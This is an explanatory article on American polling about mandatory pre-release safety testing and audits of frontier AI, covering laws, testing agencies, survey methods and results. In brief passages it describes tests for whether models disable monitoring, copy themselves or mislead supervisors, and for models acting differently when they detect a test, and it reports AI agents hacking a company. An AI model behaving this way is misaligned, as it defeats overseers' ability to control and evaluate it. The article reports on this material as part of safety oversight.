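# Public opinion polling on mandatory safety testing and independent audits of AI models

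## Safety testing, audits and how polls measure opinion on them

Polls on AI safety testing ask whether developers of the most capable AI models should have to check them for dangers before release, and who should do the checking. These models, called frontier models, are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Pollsters have asked these questions since 2023, most often of Americans, and large majorities usually support testing. Interpreting the results requires knowing what a safety test or an audit involves, which of them the law already requires, and how well a thousand respondents can represent a country.

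### What testers look for, and who they are

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Testers concentrate on a few routes to large-scale harm. For cyberattacks, they give the model software and see whether it can find flaws and write code that exploits them. Models already do this well. The AI company Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, which it previewed in April 2026, had found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For biological weapons, they test whether the model gives a person with little training more help than textbooks and a search engine would. For escape from human control, they put the model in a simulated workplace and watch whether it tries to switch off monitoring, copy itself elsewhere or mislead its supervisors.

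It is much harder for a test of this kind to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. A better prompt or better tools might bring out an ability that the test missed, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. A tested model may therefore still be unsafe, though poll questions rarely dwell on this.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. In the US government, testing is handled by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These were the first of their kind, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and, as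 the innovation-policy organisation SSTI reported, made it industry's main government contact for testing. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover assessments both before and after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

CAISI cannot demand a model or forbid a release, and companies submit their models for evaluation "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST. In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as part of President Trump's campaign to have everyone call AI "Super Intelligence", which *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses. In October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials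 to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press found in November that staff were reporting informally to the White House (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). It also reported that the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Poll respondents who say "the government" should test AI models may or may not have an office like this in mind.

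The remaining candidate is a third-party auditor, a body that is neither the developer nor the government. An "audit" can mean testing the model itself, much as CAISI does, or examining whether the company has a safety plan, whether staff follow it, and whether its internal controls work. A clean report on a company's procedures does not show what its newest model can do.

### Five proposals that polls run together

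"Mandatory safety testing" can mean at least five things.

A *duty to test* requires a company to test a model before releasing it. The company may run the tests itself, and may release the model whatever the results.

A *duty to pass*, or release approval, makes a model's release depend on its test results. The United States regulates new medicines this way. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, from the Institute for Family Studies, quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who wanted AI models released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Release approval requires an authority that can refuse a release and a standard for passing. For most AI risks, there is no agreed standard.

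In *outside review*, a government office or private body examines the model instead of the developer. The examiner may have no power to stop a release and may only send the company a report.

*Publication of results* lets the public, competitors and researchers see what the tests found. Publication and outside review can each happen without the other, since a company can publish tests it ran on itself and a government can keep the results of its own tests secret.

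*Audits after release* are repeated, usually once a year, like audits of a company's accounts. They can reveal that a developer has been ignoring its own safety plan, though perhaps not until months after a model has reached millions of users.

A person can consistently favour some of these and oppose others. Someone who distrusts the federal government might welcome published results and private audits but reject federal approval, while a duty to test might seem worthless to someone who distrusts the companies unless outsiders do the testing. Poll questions seldom let respondents make these distinctions. A question about "requiring independent safety testing before release" combines a duty to test with outside review and leaves respondents to guess what happens to a model that does badly. The policy being asked about can also change from question to question within one survey. Items in *AI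 Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, variously refer to government testing, "formal safety review" and required review.

### What American law and policy have required

The table gives the date on which each measure was signed, or in the case of SB 1047 vetoed.

| Date | Measure | Binding? | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Until January 20, 2025 | Developers report test results to the government |
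| September 29, 2024 | California SB 1047 | Never became law | Duty to test, no release at unreasonable risk, annual audits |
| September 29, 2025 | California SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Published safety plans and risk summaries |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on AI innovation and security | Voluntary for companies | Early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities |
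| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Safety plans, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| September 29, 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Voluntary | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee |

President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on strategic industries. The order required developers to notify the federal government of any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and to hand over the results of their safety tests on it. It set no pass mark and gave no official the power to block a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

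SB 1047 would have gone much further. Before releasing a model that cost more than $100 million to train, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a disaster, such as mass casualties, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer would still have judged the risk itself, so the bill did not require the kind of regulatory approval that medicines need. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored where people used them. By then, rival polls of Californians on the bill had produced very different results.

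Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not require outside review. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, the news site The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026. It is uncertain how long the state laws will stand, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, described by the law firm Pillsbury in June 2026, would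 temporarily override some of them.

Federal policy seemed to change direction in the spring of 2026. The administration had opposed pre-deployment testing, but according to the Institute for Family Studies, news broke in April that it was considering a formal government review of new models. Hassett's comparison with drug approval came in this period and prompted a round of polls on whether voters liked the idea.

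The order that Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. An earlier draft had called on developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework with access "for a period of up to 30 days" before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. The framework applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies through a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. That definition does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The order also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials finished the framework in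 August, but the White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By then, a series of security incidents had increased the pressure. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcement.

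Accounts of the accord differ on what the auditors will audit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of external auditors who would examine the technology, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Bloomberg's report, reprinted in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), described third-party safety assessments of models. Under the accord's text, as summarised in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an "independent external auditor" assesses whether the company's internal controls are working. Such an audit examines the developer and need not involve testing a model. The text also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

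Under deadlines the White House published in early December, each company is to hire its auditor by December 31, 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). At the end of 2026, no measure in the table requires a frontier model to pass a test before release in the United States. Poll respondents who want such a requirement are asking for a new policy, whereas California already requires published safety plans.

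### How a poll turns a thousand answers into a national figure

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses or telephone numbers. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, which pollsters need to calculate sampling error. For an opt-in sample, they draw from a panel of people who signed up to answer online surveys, often for small rewards. Opt-in surveys are cheap and quick, which suits a subject where the news changes every week.

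Neither method produces a sample that matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. For example, if people without a college degree make up 60% of a population but only 50 of 100 respondents, the pollster gives each of those 50 a weight of 1.2 and each graduate a weight of 0.8. If 60% of the non-graduates and 80% of the graduates support a policy, the raw result is 70% and the weighted result is 68%. The correction works as long as the non-graduates who answered resemble those who did not.

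The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling should keep a result, usually 19 times in 20. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A poll's margin of error is widest when half of respondents choose a given answer, and pollsters normally publish that maximum. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

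Weighting widens the margin of error. When some people count double and others count half, the estimate is less precise than the number of respondents implies. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of the actual estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

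The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, and weighted them by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they had passed attention checks. The margin-of-error formula for a random sample gives ±3.1 points with n = 1,007 and p = 0.5, but the pollster reports ±4.2. The reported margin is about 1.36 times larger. The design effect is a ratio of variances, so it is 1.36², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of roughly 545, meaning the survey is about as precise as a random sample of that size. Because the published margin is rounded, the effective sample could be anywhere from about 530 to 560. If unequal weights account for the whole design effect, their standard deviation is around 92% of the average weight.

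That is on the high side, but some loss is normal. Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of ±3.5 points, Claims Journal reported. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±2.8 points. The design effect is therefore about 1.53 and the effective sample 784, which is nearly 50% larger than that of the AI Policy Institute's poll, with only 20% more respondents.

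The published margin of error applies to one percentage from the full sample. Results for a single party are much less precise. Republicans make up 34% of the AI Policy Institute's weighted sample, or about 340 people, and with the same design effect their margin is about ±7 points. Comparisons between polls are also less precise, because both polls have sampling error. If two independent surveys each have a margin of ±4.2 points, the margin on the change between them is 4.2 × √2, or ±5.9 points, so a four-point rise could easily be due to chance.

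These calculations account only for chance, but much of the error in a poll can come from other sources, and wording is a large one. In the Institute for Family Studies' survey of May 2026, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported vetting AI models when the question presented it as a White House proposal. The two groups gave nearly equal support on questions about evaluating AI for national security and family well-being, which didn't mention the White House. The questions also differed in substance, so this is not a clean experiment, but it suggests that saying who proposed a policy could change a subgroup's support by several points, an effect the margin of error doesn't include.

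The other large source of error is who joins a panel. People who sign up to answer surveys online probably spend more time on the internet than their neighbours, and may have used AI more or read more about it. Weighting by age, race and past vote does not correct this unless people of the same age, race and vote hold the same views on AI whether or not they join panels. Probability samples have a milder version of the problem, because many of the people drawn at random never respond. The margin of error for an opt-in survey therefore describes the precision of the estimate only if the weighted panel members behave like a random sample of the public. Adding respondents from the same panel narrows the margin but does not reduce the bias, so a survey that recruits people by a different method is a better check than a larger one that recruits them the same way.

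## How many Americans want testing to be required

A person can approve of safety testing without wanting a law that requires it, and may be content with the present voluntary arrangement. To measure support for a requirement, a pollster has to put the obligation into the question, either by asking about "requiring" testing or by making people choose between compulsory and voluntary testing.

Some figures that look like support for mandatory testing come from questions that don't specify a requirement. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 76% of Republican voters (572 of 750) supported a plan that "would allow the federal government to test advanced AI systems" before their release, but companies might still be free to refuse. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans said independent experts should conduct safety tests. The question was about who should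 run the tests, and respondents may or may not have wanted the law to require them.

In June 2026 polling by the AI Policy Institute, 71% of respondents supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release, and 13% opposed it. Fewer respondents, 59%, supported the government's existing voluntary tests, and 23% opposed them. One likely reason for the difference is that the bill left testing to the companies, whereas government experts carry out the existing tests. When asked to choose between required and voluntary government review, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. That question didn't offer the option of no review, so some of the 65% may have disliked both.

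### Compulsory testing against the alternatives

Morning Consult polled 750 Republicans on May 8–10, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Given three approaches to overseeing advanced AI, 71% chose the statement that "independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems." Another 17% preferred companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards, mandatory or voluntary. The margin of error is ±4 points, and the sample excludes independents who lean Republican.

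This question tests support more strictly than asking people whether they favor a rule, because it gives those who think companies can manage by themselves an answer to pick. But it had no "not sure" option, which up to 17% of respondents chose on other questions in the survey. Respondents had also just read that President Trump was considering government tests and wanted some safeguards on advanced AI, which may have made the idea more attractive to Republicans. The poll's sponsor wrote to the White House the week it released the results, recommending mandatory testing of frontier models, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*.

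Some respondents do not seem to have held a firm view on whether safety checks should be mandatory. In a separate question, 634 of the 750 supported requiring advanced AI companies to undergo independent third-party audits. But 216 had chosen voluntary testing or no testing over mandatory testing. Those groups total 850, so at least 100 people, or 13% of the weighted sample, gave both answers. A few may have had a good reason, since an audit can examine a company's procedures without testing its models. Others may have supported audits because the question offered no alternative.

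### Review by outsiders before release

On May 7, 2026, the online pollster YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank focused on marriage and family life. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral.

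The "20 to 1" in the title is approximate. The 4% who were opposed could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5% before rounding, so the ratio in the sample could be anywhere from 18 to 1 to 24 to 1, and it depends on the answers of a few dozen people. It is safer to say that opposition was tiny in both camps, at 3% of Trump voters and 5% of Harris voters. The institute describes the policy as vetting in one place and as "mandatory safety evaluations" in another, and the administration was still considering what form a review might take, so supporters could have had in mind anything from a report to a veto.

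The institute also asked what the tests should cover. Among voters, 88% wanted AI systems evaluated for national security, and 87% wanted them evaluated for their effect on the well-being of children and families. The pollster then listed 11 kinds of harm in random order, including national security, mental health, privacy, scams and harm to the elderly, and majorities wanted evaluation for every one.

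The institute's researchers conclude that voters want broader testing than the policy establishment in Washington does. The answers support their conclusion about breadth. However, respondents did not have to rank the harms or choose between them, so the near-tie between 88% and 87% does not show that voters would give national security and family life equal priority. Some of these harms would also be hard to test for before release. A tester can find out fairly quickly whether a model writes working attack code, while an effect on teenagers' mental health might take months of use to appear.

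The survey company Verasight paid for its own *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. Its questions about regulation did not mention the White House. In the survey, 89% supported requiring AI companies to submit their most powerful systems to independent outside evaluators before release. The same share supported requiring companies to publish the results of their safety tests on those systems.

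In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of respondents supported independent review, including 53% who strongly supported it, and 55% strongly supported publication. Neither question had a neutral or unsure option. When Verasight included one in a question about whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% chose it. Some of the 89% would presumably have done the same on independent review.

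### Proof of safety and the power to stop a release

The Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults on September 6–11, 2025 whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", and 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, 79% said yes, 10% said no and 10% were unsure. The poll, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), was conducted for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. The、requirement it asked about is stricter than a rule on review or publication, which companies could follow and still release a dangerous model.

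In the same survey, 63% of adults thought AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, with weapons and blackmail given as examples. At least 13% therefore wanted proof of safety without saying that they expected such dangers. They may see it as an ordinary precaution, like those for cars or medicines.

A literal requirement to prove safety would be very hard to meet without agreed standards, and the question covered all AI systems, including ones far less capable than frontier models. Some respondents probably meant only that a company should have passed sensible tests.

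A power to block releases puts the burden on the government, because a company can release its model unless an official finds a reason to stop it. Verasight found that 81% supported giving the federal government this authority over any AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", and 19% opposed it. Support was eight points lower than for independent review, and strong support was also lower, at 45%. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans about a narrower power to delay a release after national security experts had determined that a system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, and 81% said yes and 8% said no. In both questions, someone has already established the risk. Officials would often have to decide on disputed evidence, and these polls don't show how many people would trust them to do so.

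The testing requirement most like drug approval appeared in a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), which polled 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7, 2025. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79% wanted new AI programs to pass a government-run test before deployment if they make decisions that significantly affect people's lives, for example in employment or legal services. Many of these programs would not be frontier models.

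Republicans in the Morning Consult poll also chose between two versions of approval. Half preferred a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines, 41% preferred a rule that the government must approve AI systems as safe and secure before release, and 9% wanted neither. The FDA approves medicines before they are sold, so the two options describe nearly the same policy and the split between them means little. The combined 91% probably overstates support for approval, because respondents could not choose a milder requirement such as tests run by the companies.

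A pause on development would go further than any of these rules, since it would stop companies from building advanced AI as well as releasing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe.

### Massachusetts

The MassINC Polling Group surveyed 1,264 registered Massachusetts voters between June 23 and July 1, 2026, about rules that their legislature was considering. The sponsor was Anthropic, which has long supported stronger government oversight than many of its competitors do, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH. The pollster drew names from the state's voter file rather than a panel of volunteers, and reached people by telephone, text message and online. The margin of error is ±3.7 points.

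In the MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), 75% supported and 13% opposed requiring the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, with penalties for failing to comply. In a separate question that mentioned only safety plans and incident reports, 79% supported adopting requirements like those of New York and California.

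Individual rules had more support than the package. The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reports 84% support for making companies regularly check whether their systems could cause very serious harm, and 85% for making them check whether their safety steps are working. Support was 90% for making them report within 24 hours any urgent problem that could soon kill or seriously hurt people. Fines of up to $1 million per violation had the least support of the nine rules, at 77%. Part of the difference is that 12% gave no opinion on the package, compared with 5% to 8% on every rule except the fines.

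None of the nine rules in the survey involved an outside examiner, although GBH reported that the bill before the state Senate would have set up a commission to consider matters such as hiring third-party auditors. The survey is therefore evidence of support for requiring testing and the publication of safety plans, but it did not measure support for independent audits.

Support was also lower when respondents could choose to leave safety to the companies. Fifty-nine percent chose government oversight of companies whose models create serious risks, 23% thought companies should be responsible for their own models without government interference, and 18% had no opinion.

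### The polls side by side

The table groups the main results by the five proposals set out earlier, with two questions about testing in general at the top for comparison. It also includes the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found 86% support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. All figures are percentages. "Neither" covers people who were neutral, unsure or gave no answer, and a dash means the pollster didn't offer that choice.

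| Proposal | Poll | Respondents | What the question described | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely voters | Government tests that companies agree to | 59 | 23 | 18 |
| No requirement | Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Republican voters | Allowing the government to test | 76 | 12 | 11 |
| Duty to test | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely voters | Tests by companies before release | 71 | 13 | 16 |
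| Duty to test | MassINC Polling Group, June–July 2026 | Massachusetts voters | Regular checks for very serious harm | 84 | 9 | 6 |
| Duty to pass | Demand Progress, September 2025 | Adults | Proof of safety before release | 76 | 12 | 12 |
| Duty to pass | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | Adults | Passing a government-run test | 79 | 21 (with neither) | |
| Duty to pass | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Meeting independent standards, even if development slows | 86 | 9 | 5 |
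| Duty to pass | Verasight, June 2026 | Adults | Federal power to block a risky system | 81 | 19 | – |
| Duty to pass | Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Republican voters | Federal power to delay a dangerous system | 81 | 8 | 10 |
| Outside review | Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | Voters | White House proposal to vet AI systems | 82 | 4 | 14 |
| Outside review | Verasight, June 2026 | Adults | Third-party review before deployment | 89 | 11 | – |
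| Outside review | Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Republican voters | Independent testing by law, against voluntary or no testing | 71 | 29 | – |
| Outside review | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely voters | Required government review, against voluntary review | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| Publication | Verasight, June 2026 | Adults | Publishing safety test results | 89 | 11 | – |
| Audits | Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Republican voters | Third-party audits, with no timing given | 85 | 7 | 8 |
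| Several at once | MassINC Polling Group, June–July 2026 | Massachusetts voters | Risk assessment, safety plans, incident reports and penalties | 75 | 13 | 12 |

Whenever pollsters simply asked people whether they supported or opposed a requirement and published both figures, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least four to one. When respondents chose between a requirement and a weaker alternative, between 65% and 71% chose the requirement.

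Much of the variation in the headline numbers comes from how many people took no side. The first two questions in the table involved no requirement. Among the other national questions that asked whether people supported or opposed testing, review or proof of safety, support ranges from 71% for the AI Policy Institute's bill to 89% for Verasight's independent review. Among only the people who took a side, it ranges from 85%, again for the AI Policy Institute's bill, to 95% for the Institute for Family Studies' question, which moves above Verasight's. This narrows the range from 18 points to about 11. People without a view would not necessarily split the same way if pressed, but the gap between 89% and 82% does not show that third-party review is more popular than review by the White House.

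The table also can't be used to rank the five proposals, because the polls covered different people and different sets of AI systems, and only some gave arguments against the policy. Comparisons within one survey are safer. Verasight's respondents answered all three of its items in the same format, so the eight-point drop from review to blocking probably reflects some real reluctance to let the government stop a release. No row describes annual audits like those Illinois will require from 2028. The closest is the audit question for Republicans, which didn't specify when or how often the audits would happen.

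### Differences by party and age

Party gaps in overall support are mostly small. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review. Publishing test results had 90% and 88% support, and federal power to block a release had 83% and 80%. If each party made up about a third of the sample, chance could produce gaps of around four points on review and publication and five on blocking. The AI Policy Institute found 72% support in both parties for its bill on pre-release tests.

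Partisan differences appear when a question mentions the current administration or asks people to choose between required and voluntary review. Support for vetting was 11 points higher among Trump voters than Harris voters when it was presented as a White House proposal. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were favourable to the government's existing tests, while 62% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats preferred required review to voluntary review. The margin of error for comparing parties in that survey is about ±10 points, so neither gap is reliable by itself. Still, the pattern makes sense if Republicans are more comfortable with what the Trump administration is doing and Democrats are more willing to compel companies.

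The partisan gap in strong support was wider in Massachusetts. Koczela (2026), in *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, averaged the share who "strongly support" each of the nine rules and got 75% for Democrats, 71% for independents and others, and 56% for Republicans. (GBH reported the 56% as the average support of all respondents, but their average was 68%, counting strong support alone.) Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 55% of the sample. With 45% Democrats, 45% Republicans and 10% others, the average would still be 66%, assuming that Republicans in Massachusetts think like Republicans elsewhere, which they may not.

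People with weaker ties to politics are less supportive than Democrats or Republicans, mainly because more of them are unsure. On the AI Policy Institute's bill, 22% of independents were unsure, compared with 13% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans, while only 9% of independents were opposed. In the Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured the government-run test. Overall support was 79%, so it must have been lower among everyone else. In the Demand Progress poll, only about six in ten of the 300 unregistered adults wanted proof of safety, assuming the pollster weighted adults and registered voters consistently.

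In Verasight's survey, support for publishing test results rose from 83% among adults under 30 to 96% among those 65 and over, and support for independent review rose from 84% to 94%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Worry may explain them, since 56% of the oldest group were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control, compared with 34% of the youngest. But the gap was only four points on federal power to block a release, and the least supportive group was people aged 30 to 49, at 77%.

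Other polls do not show the same age pattern. The Institute for Family Studies found large majorities in every generation from Generation Z to the baby boomers, although it left out the oldest voters because its sample had only 26 of them. In Massachusetts, strong support for the nine rules averaged 66% among voters under 30 and 69% among those 60 and over.

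## Whether support has grown since 2023

Pollsters measure a trend in public opinion by asking the same population the same question, by the same method, at different times. If the wording, population or method changes, a difference in results could come from that change rather than from a shift in opinion.

No pollster seems to have asked about testing frontier models in this way from 2023 to 2026. The most similar polls suggest that support for testing was high from the start and has stayed roughly level. Attitudes to AI in general have changed more, though not always in the same direction.

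### The first polls

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Monmouth University (2023) interviewed a random sample of 805 American adults by telephone. Fifty-five percent favoured having a federal agency regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, and 41% were opposed (margin of error ±5.7 points). Support was 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. Testing came into the question only through the comparison with the FDA.

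Three years later, 80% of adults favoured a new federal agency for AI, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Some of the 25-point difference may be a real change, but the two polls differ too much to establish how much. The later survey used opt-in online panels, and the program briefs its respondents on each policy before they answer. Its proposed agency would monitor AI programs, define best practices, advise on policy and enforce regulation, whereas Monmouth's comparison suggested an agency that approves products.

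Other early figures are just as hard to compare. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) cites a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 71% of Americans wanted national regulations on AI, well above Monmouth's 55%. An early Fox News survey found that 76% of voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and in May 2026 Fox News found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address the issue. The similarity of the two Fox News figures doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, because a person can want regulation without thinking it urgent.

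Pollsters asked about slowing down or regulating AI before they asked about testing in detail. In a 2023 survey covered in Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey*, 56% wanted a federal body to regulate AI, 72% wanted development to slow down, and 8% wanted it to speed up.

By June 2024, the AI Policy Institute was asking about something close to release approval. In its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% of 1,481 voters preferred requiring companies to take safety measures and a government board to certify new models before release, while 24% preferred letting companies regulate themselves. Those figures add up to 104%, so some respondents must have backed both, even though the institute says the question forced a choice between four approaches. In the same poll, respondents ranked the priorities in a Senate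 plan for AI policy, and 63% preferred requiring safety tests and evaluations of powerful systems.

### Guardrails or no regulation

From 2025, the AI Policy Institute offered a simpler choice. Respondents could favor leaving AI systems unregulated and holding users responsible for anything illegal they did with them, or requiring companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models.

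| Fieldwork | Respondents | Safety rules | No regulation | Not sure | Safety rules, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,228 Americans | 73% | 7% | 20% | 91% |
| January 2026 | 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts | 81% | 8% | 11% | 91% |
| February 2026 | 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races | 81% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters nationwide | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |

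The first row comes from Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. In that 2025 poll, the option in favour of rules also required a government board to approve a model before its release. The 2026 option still required companies to prevent their models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, but it did not mention a board, approval or testing. Some people who were wary of a government board in 2025 might have accepted this milder version without changing their minds.

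The polls also sampled different populations. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the two surveys from the start of 2026, which covered only places with close races. Voters there aren't a national sample, and they may have seen more political advertising than people elsewhere. Only the polls in the first and last rows are national, and support rose five points between them. If the 2025 poll was about as precise as the 2026 one, the margin of error on that change is nearly six points.

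The last column varies less than the others. Among people who picked one of the two options, about 91% chose safety rules in three of the polls and 93% did in the fourth. Nearly all of the apparent growth in support comes from fewer people being unsure. That may be a real change, if people who had no view in 2025 have since formed one, but it could also come from the simpler option or from surveying likely voters, who tend to follow politics more closely.

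Opinion moved further on the institute's question asking people to choose between no regulation and a ban on more powerful systems. In January 2025, 48% preferred the ban, 18% preferred no regulation, and about a third were unsure. By June 2026, 63% preferred the ban and 17% preferred no regulation. The 15-point increase in support for the ban is too large to attribute to chance, and most of it again came from people who would previously have been unsure.

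Where a poll takes place can matter as much as when. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents in the House districts were more concerned than excited about AI. About two weeks later, the figure in the Senate states was 55%. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) puts the national figure for June at 56%. Concern therefore appears to have fallen nine points since the start of the year if the June figure is compared with the House districts, but to have risen one point if it is compared with the Senate states.

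### The Maryland surveys

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, whose 2025 survey appeared in the previous section, has a better series on testing. It has asked national samples three times whether AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, should have to pass a test before general use, and whether the government should be able to audit them once they are in use.

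| Fieldwork | Respondents | Test before use | Republicans | Democrats | Audits of programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,610 registered voters | 81% | 76% | 88% | 77% |
| July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | 79% | 84% | 81% | 78% |
| February 2026 | 2,509 adults | 78% | 78% | 82% | 74% |

Overall support for testing fell by two or three points in two years, and support for audits fell by a similar amount. Sampling error alone could explain either drop, and neither suggests that support has grown.

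The Program for Public Consultation's first two surveys, *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used identical wording for the testing proposal and the same five arguments for it and five against. But the population changed from registered voters to all adults, and the program changed its panel suppliers. The share of respondents who had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI fell from 75% to 69%, and the share who had heard nothing at all rose from 4% to 9%. Americans can hardly have become less aware of AI over those 18 months, so the second sample must have included more people who pay little attention to the news. The 2025 and 2026 surveys make a fairer comparison because both covered adults and drew on the same suppliers. Support for testing differed by only one point between them.

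Ratings of the testing proposal also suggest that support did not become stronger between 2024 and 2025. The program asked how acceptable the proposal was on a scale from 0 to 10, and 71% gave it a 6 or higher in 2024, compared with 70% in 2025.

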